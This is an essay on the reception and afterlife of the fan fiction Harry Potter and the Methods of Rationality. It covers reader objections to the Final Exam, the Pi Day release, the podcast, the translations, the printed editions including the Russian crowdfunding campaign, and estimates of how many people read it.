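The most common complaint was that Voldemort should have taken Harry's wand. Harry had needed it to swear the vow, but Voldemort had no obvious reason to let him keep it afterwards. One commenter in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion* accused Reddit users of inventing most of their objections after the fact, but made an exception for the wand, which a few people had mentioned before chapter 114 came out.

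Readers were bothered by the inconsistency in Voldemort's behavior. He casts nearly thirty protective charms before a private conversation, and in this scene he takes the precaution of stripping Harry of his clothes. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* (2015), one reader argued that plenty of fictional villains are careless, but that for this one such mistakes came close to "character derailment". Another commenter answered with a list of Voldemort's earlier blunders, including the prison break, which would have killed him if Harry had not risked his own life. Overconfidence is a possible explanation, but one reader thought it failed a standard Harry himself sets in chapter 108, that a good explanation has to make the event look likely in advance. Nothing about Voldemort's overconfidence had led this reader to expect such a lapse.

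Yudkowsky took the complaint seriously enough to consider rewriting chapter 113. In the new version, most of the Death Eaters would watch the surroundings, because Voldemort would expect any trouble to come from outside. Voldemort would make Harry point his wand at the ground, then have a Death Eater paralyse all of Harry's body except his heart, lungs, mouth and eyes. Yudkowsky asked LessWrong readers about the change. Some told him that extra precautions would only make it harder to explain why Harry still had his wand. Several preferred to give Voldemort a reason to leave Harry armed, such as that Harry might have to demonstrate a secret spell. Another reader begged him not to touch the chapter.

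He doesn't seem to have made the change. In deenaik's copy, made after the exam, chapter 114 still has the Death Eaters standing in a curve with their wands levelled and never mentions paralysis. In a 2020 podcast interview, Yudkowsky said Voldemort's biggest error was bringing in 36 Death Eaters.

Another objection was that readers couldn't know what magic allows. The story never shows Harry casting a spell on his own wand. A commenter in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* argued that a gun can't fire at itself and a wizard in this world can't levitate himself, so a wand might well not count as touching itself. The best clue was a passage in chapter 91 where Harry notices that his wand has survived some minor damage. The commenter suggested an easy fix, which was to have Harry varnish the wand in that chapter and later Transfigure the varnish.

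This criticism of the solution's last detail is fair, but it does less damage to the exam. Yudkowsky had asked only for a viable solution, and a reader who doubted that a wand could act on itself could send the thread through Harry's finger and the ground instead. The more serious problem is that Harry still has his wand. A Voldemort as careful as the one Yudkowsky had written would have taken it away, but Yudkowsky had to let Harry keep it because he has almost no magic without it, which would have left readers with almost no puzzle.

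Readers were still arguing about this ten years later in the comments under the interview by Gretta. One complained that beating a powerful enemy ought to take a lot of preparation, and that readers could have applied that lesson in their own lives. Another replied that a clever enemy will have prepared for all the preparations, so the most likely way to beat him is with something he has never seen.

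### Pi Day

Chapter 122 came out on time on the morning of 14 March, Pi Day in countries that write the date as 3/14. An early comment in *[FINAL CHAPTER] Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread* (2015) begins, "Really good ending chapter."

Oliver Habryka coordinated parties for readers to mark the end, and on 4 March he opened a LessWrong thread to help people organise them. The main party was in Berkeley. Readers in cities without one were to go to any nearby Pi Day celebration and look for each other, with 6 p.m. as the default time. Yudkowsky had "no idea how well this will work", but thought it was better than nothing.

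Yudkowsky took questions at the Berkeley party, which a reader later transcribed from video in *HPMOR Q&A by Eliezer at Wrap Party in Berkeley*. The first questioner, speaking for the HPMOR readers on Reddit, challenged his claim that he never planted red herrings. He has since admitted to one accidental red herring. Harry feels a sense of doom around Quirrell, and in a nearby chapter he thinks about how time-reversed matter would explode on contact with ordinary matter. Some readers concluded that Quirrell was Harry himself, travelling back in time. Yudkowsky said that this made sense and that he would have cut the passage if he had foreseen it.

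Vice interviewed Yudkowsky that year, but the fuller verdicts on the ending came from readers and bloggers. One blogger wrote in May that the details of Harry's victory didn't matter to him, because by then none of Harry's trials seemed to matter. He had the impression that many fans, who cared a good deal about the tactics, were also disappointed because Voldemort had lost by acting like a typical evil overlord.

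### The Hugo and the epilogue

Four days before the serial ended, Yudkowsky asked readers who were members of the World Science Fiction Convention to nominate HPMOR for Best Novel in the 2016 Hugo Awards if they thought it deserved it. He had been planning the request for years, and made it in the same note where he asked for help reaching Rowling about a printed edition. He didn't ask for votes, since he couldn't know what else would be on the ballot. Fans had already raised the idea of a nomination on LessWrong in 2011 and 2012. HPMOR was not among the five finalists, and N. K. Jemisin's *The Fifth Season* won.

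Yudkowsky also said in that note that he had an epilogue but would hold it back for at least a year so that other fan fiction writers could continue the story first. He had written it years earlier, and the rewrite it needed would have delayed the final chapters. He was more worried about public relations. The epilogue is set in the characters' seventh year at Hogwarts, and he expected its content to cause controversy that would hurt the projects people associated with him. Cutting the controversial parts would have left a large hole in the plot.

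By July 2025 he had two epilogues. He told Gretta that every year or two he took out the first and tried to fix its tone, which no longer matched the end of the book, but he had never had the energy to finish. On one of those occasions he instead wrote a complete second epilogue, set immediately after chapter 122. He would have preferred to publish the first one before it, but he was thinking of releasing the second before his next nonfiction book came out on 16 September 2025. He warned that readers might have to wait a while if it missed that date. Neither epilogue seems to have appeared since.

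## Podcast, translations, printed books and the size of the readership

Yudkowsky published HPMOR for free on a website, and readers recorded, translated and printed it, nearly always without pay. The podcast alone seems to have taken about as long as the serial.

### Brodski's podcast

Eneasz Brodski listened to audiobooks to get through the duller parts of his office job. He wanted to read HPMOR, but he had to look at spreadsheets. He recalls on The Methods of Rationality Podcast's *About* page that he wished for an audio version for several weeks before realizing he could record one himself, since he could read and talk and a microphone couldn't cost that much. Within a week he had a microphone, the editing program Audacity and a printout of chapter 1. He launched the podcast in 2011 with a short LessWrong post, *harry potter and the methods of rationality podcast*, and promised a new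 chapter every Wednesday.

At first he turned down people who offered to play characters. He explains in his *(65) Production Notes* that he didn't want to depend on anyone else for lines for months. Then he let in a few close friends, figuring he could always go to their homes with a computer and insist that they record. The friend who played Hermione moved away but kept sending her lines in plenty of time, recorded on slightly worse equipment. The cast eventually grew to 110 voice actors, according to Fanlore.

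About half of the voice actors lived near Eneasz Brodski and could use his recording setup. Brodski wrote in *(86d) Production Notes* that he wasn't comfortable asking the rest to spend $100 on a microphone for somebody else's podcast, and he couldn't afford a studio, so the sound was uneven. When listeners complained that Mad-Eye Moody, a veteran hunter of dark wizards, spoke too fast and too quietly, Brodski slowed the recording and raised its volume. He could do much less about the echo on the lines of Tracey Davis, a student, but he kept the actress because he thought she was perfect.

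Brodski hadn't planned any sound effects, but in chapter 1 Harry writes a letter that the printed text sets in italics, which a listener can't hear. He tried an echo, which people told him sounded far too imposing, and then the scratch of a pencil on paper, which worked. He describes this in *(1) Production Notes*, written after he had re-recorded the chapter because the original embarrassed him. A rocket escape in chapter 59 lasts a few seconds in the story but takes several minutes to read aloud, and he decided in *(59) Production Notes* that nobody would want to hear a rocket roar for that long. The Final Exam chapter has a crowd of Death Eaters with disguised voices. Lowering everyone's pitch made them all sound alike, so he distorted different voices in different ways.

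For each chapter he had to decide how to phrase the narration, choose effects, contact the actors, wait for their recordings and mix everything together. In *(103) Production Notes* he complains mildly that he was more than halfway through reading the new chapter before he stopped planning the episode and lost himself in the story. He came closest to timing the work in *(Essays 1) Production Notes*, which describes a 3,000-word essay he recorded during one of Yudkowsky's gaps. With no music, effects or other voices, he put it together in about three hours, which he called "amazingly fast", but then disliked his own excited delivery and started again. At that rate the whole serial would have taken 660 hours without a cast. The real figure must be far higher, since for a run of chapters about Hermione's club of young heroines he was splicing eight audio tracks every week, according to *(74b)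 Production Notes*.

He split chapter 86 into five episodes. By the end of them he had nearly caught up with Yudkowsky, as he noted in *(86e) Production Notes*. From then on he too had to wait for new chapters.

The date of the last episode is uncertain. In *(113) Production Notes*, written just after a World Science Fiction Convention and so almost certainly in late summer 2015, Brodski expected to finish in the last week of December, and joked that he was inviting the planning fallacy. The site lists 13 later episodes, which at his intended pace of one a fortnight would have run until about March 2016. Fanlore gives 29 August 2016, which is plausible if he fell further behind, though it could also be the day he finished assembling the full audiobook. The audiobook's download page offers all 122 chapters as a single 67-hour file.

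The recording was a finalist in 2012 and 2015 for the Parsec Awards, which honour science fiction and fantasy podcasts. Brodski then recorded other authors' rationalist fiction until July 2019, when he posted a farewell episode. Zuber and Eneasz's *Announcements* page still lists that episode.

Anyone looking for "the HPMOR audiobook" today may find a different solo reading by Jack Voraces, a professional audiobook narrator who recorded the serial with Yudkowsky's permission. On the podcast's page, Voraces (2023) says that he doesn't intend to make money from it and hopes it will grow into a free 500-hour audiobook. He recorded each chapter live on the chat service Discord on Monday evenings, and was releasing chapters 86 to 94 in May and June 2023.

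### Translations

By Fanlore's count, volunteers have translated at least parts of HPMOR into fifteen languages, including Chinese, Czech, French, German, Hebrew, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Latvian, Norwegian, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Ukrainian.

The translations differ in how much of the story they cover. The Russian one is complete, but the Swedish skeptics' association Vetenskap och Folkbildning offers only chapters 1 to 10. Several other translators worked as Yudkowsky did, posting a chapter at a time on FanFiction.Net without knowing how long the story would be. AdrienH started the French version in April 2011, geobreed the Indonesian one in January 2013, and Rhaidot the Spanish one that July. Anyone could begin a translation and drop it, so probably fewer than fifteen languages have a complete one.

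Russian volunteers had an organised team at hpmor.ru by December 2012, when Yudkowsky thanked sixteen people there by name or username in his note to chapter 87. He had noticed that many of the people mentioning "hpmor" on Twitter were in Russia, and he told the team that whatever they were doing was working.

### Free to share, impossible to sell

To sell HPMOR, a publisher would need permission from both Yudkowsky, who owns the text, and Rowling, who owns the characters and the world. Rowling had ruled out commercial use. The book could still circulate free on the web, but somebody has to pay for printed copies.

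In May 2012 a reader put a printed version on Lulu, a website that prints books to order, at base cost and with no profit. Yudkowsky suspected that the Dark Lord Potter forum had got it removed, because it vanished moments after someone there wrongly accused him of selling it for profit. The timing fits his guess, but he had no direct evidence of a complaint. He said he would "neither permit nor deny" printed copies but accepted that they were inevitable, which was a sensible position given that he didn't own the rights to Harry Potter.

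E. L. James got round the problem by changing the characters' names in her *Twilight* fan fiction and selling it as *Fifty Shades of Grey*. When Vice's interviewer suggested something similar in 2015, Yudkowsky said that it was impossible, because many scenes in HPMOR make sense only in the light of scenes in Rowling's books. Professor Quirrell's identity supports his point, since it affects readers quite differently if they don't know the original.

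Yudkowsky would need Rowling's consent to publish the story as a book, and he had decided long before finishing it that he would ask. In March 2015 he appealed for anyone who could put him in touch with her or, failing that, with Daniel Radcliffe, who plays Harry in the films. He imagined a book called *HJPEV and the Methods of Rationality*, after his hero's initials, with all profits going to a British charity. He didn't have high hopes, but he had a rule about trying things before deciding they were impossible. Nothing seems to have come of it.

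The Russian news site Meduza reported in October 2018 that Rowling and her agents had refused a different request, from the large Russian publisher Eksmo, to publish HPMOR commercially. The refusal suggests that considerable demand from readers wasn't enough to persuade her, though it doesn't prove that she would have rejected a charity edition.

### Twenty-one thousand copies in Russian

By then Russian fans were printing it without a publisher. Mikhail Samin started a non-commercial crowdfunding campaign on Planeta.ru on 17 July 2018. He had previously led Russia's Pastafarian church and published its scripture, *The Gospel of the Flying Spaghetti Monster*. About 200 people helped him with the campaign. Lin Lobaryov, a former chief editor of the fantasy magazine *Mir Fantastiki*, put the three volumes together, and Yudkowsky wrote an introduction.

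Samin wanted 1.086 million rubles (about $17,000) for 1,000 copies, and he had it within 30 hours. When the campaign closed on 30 September, 7,278 people had given 11.4 million rubles (about $175,000). It was the biggest crowdfunding project in Russian history for one day, until a campaign for a translation of the board game *Gloomhaven* overtook it. The response surprised Yudkowsky.

The money paid for about 21,000 copies, almost three for every contributor. Contributions were about ten times the target, but the print run was twenty-one times the original plan. Each copy therefore required roughly 540 rubles in contributions instead of nearly 1,100, presumably because large print runs are cheaper per book. Samin sent some copies to libraries and others to schools as prizes for students who had won academic olympiads.

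In July 2013, in a note to chapter 94 of HPMOR, Yudkowsky announced that "certain parties", whom he didn't name, were distributing free paperbacks of chapters 1 to 17 in places where exceptionally talented young people might find them. His examples were Stuyvesant High School in New York, MIT's campus and Facebook's offices. Readers who lived near a promising location could look it up on a list, or argue for adding it, and offer to distribute copies there. He also asked for testimonials from academics, senior managers and former contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

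The paperbacks ended at the same point as Yudkowsky's 2012 British English revisions, so these students read the toned-down version of Draco. The books contained about a seventh of the chapters, and the students had to go online for the rest.

### How many people read it?

Yudkowsky published the fullest set of figures in April 2012, with chapter 85. The others come from a LessWrong discussion in late 2012, his later notes and Fanlore.

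| Measure | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Pageviews on FanFiction.Net | April 2012 | 9,403,977 |
| Pageviews on the new hpmor.com | April 2012 | 435,362 |
| Facebook "likes" | April 2012 | 2,934 |
| Reviews | April 2012 | 17,417 |
| FanFiction.Net users listing it as a favorite | Late 2012 | About 9,600 |
| FanFiction.Net users following it | Late 2012 | About 8,600 |
| Accounts that had left a review | Late 2012 | 6,838 |
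| Subscribers to the HPMOR section of Reddit | December 2012 | 2,400 |
| Reviews | Early 2017 | Nearly 33,000 |

The 9.4 million pageviews are the easiest figure to misread, because every page loaded counts as one view and each chapter had its own page. Someone who read the whole story in April 2012 produced at least 85 pageviews. Dividing 9.4 million by 85 gives about 110,000 complete readings. The new hpmor.com, only about two months old, adds about 5,000 more.

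The figure of 110,000 isn't a count of people either. Someone who reads the story twice counts as two readings, and two people who each read half of it count as one. Rereading therefore makes the figure too high as a count of people, while quitting early makes it too low. Suppose that half the views came from people who read all 85 chapters once and half from people who quit after five. Then about 55,000 people finished and 940,000 quit. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the example shows that far more people may have read some of the story than finished it.

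Both effects, though, reduce the number of people who could have read everything, because views from dropouts, rereaders and fans reloading the page didn't go towards anyone's first complete reading. So at most roughly 110,000 people could have read all 85 chapters on FanFiction.Net by that spring, and the true number was surely lower. The site's counter didn't include people who read the fan-made PDF and e-book files instead.

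Reviews look more reliable, because each has a name and a date. In late 2012 Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, downloaded the username, chapter and date of every review of HPMOR on FanFiction.Net. Raw totals favour old chapters, which have had longer to collect reviews, and especially chapters that were followed by a long gap, because readers who reach the latest chapter stop there and comment. Branwen therefore also counted the reviews posted within seven days of each chapter's publication. For chapters 16 to 23, these counts ranged from 125 to 209.

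One LessWrong user wondered whether Yudkowsky got more reviews when he told readers how much they mattered to him, so Branwen checked the one plea he could find in his saved notes. In the note to chapter 18, Yudkowsky had thanked readers for more than three thousand reviews but pointed out that *My Immortal*, a notoriously terrible Harry Potter story, had over eleven thousand. The plea made no visible difference. Chapter 18 got 199 reviews in its first week, the same number as chapter 17, and chapter 19 got 159.

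Branwen then tried to measure how long reviewers kept reviewing, using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Reviewers seemed to stop at a higher rate in the later chapters. This is consistent with the long gaps driving readers away, but Branwen couldn't distinguish people who had stopped reading from those who had only stopped reviewing. He also didn't try to work out whether the reviews were favourable. Unsigned reviews all appeared under the name "Guest", so the 6,838 accounts were fewer than the number of people who had written reviews.

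A commenter on Branwen's analysis cited the "1% rule", a rule of thumb that one viewer in a hundred takes part in any meaningful way. Applying it to the 6,838 reviewer accounts gives about 680,000 readers, which is one way to arrive at the "hundreds of thousands" that people later claimed for HPMOR. But 9.4 million pageviews spread over 680,000 people is about 14 chapters each, so both figures can be right only if the typical reader gave up early.

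The later evidence doesn't change this much. If pageviews had grown in step with reviews, FanFiction.Net would have recorded about 18 million by early 2017, enough for some 146,000 readings of all 122 chapters. This estimate is crude and probably too generous, since the Final Exam alone brought in well over a thousand reviews that Yudkowsky had asked for. The audio versions add listeners, but not obviously hundreds of thousands. Early on, Brodski celebrated his podcast passing 9,000 downloads, a little over 800 an episode, in *HPMoR Podcast Over 9000 = New Trailer*. Voraces has had about 3 million downloads over 137 episodes, or about 22,000 complete listenings.

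Most other counts are poor measures of the readership. The Reddit section grew from just over 100 subscribers to 2,400 between April and December 2012, but the readership plainly didn't grow twentyfold in those eight months. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong's users, a quarter of the 1,636 respondents, or about 400 people, had found the site through HPMOR. That is an impressive share for a small forum, but 400 people is a tiny fraction of any estimate of the readership.

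"Hundreds of thousands" is believable, then, as the number of people who have read at least a few chapters, and may be too low. The evidence doesn't support that figure for people who have finished the story. Tens of thousands is a safe estimate for that group, and somewhat over 100,000 is quite possible once hpmor.com, the e-books, the recordings and the translations are counted.
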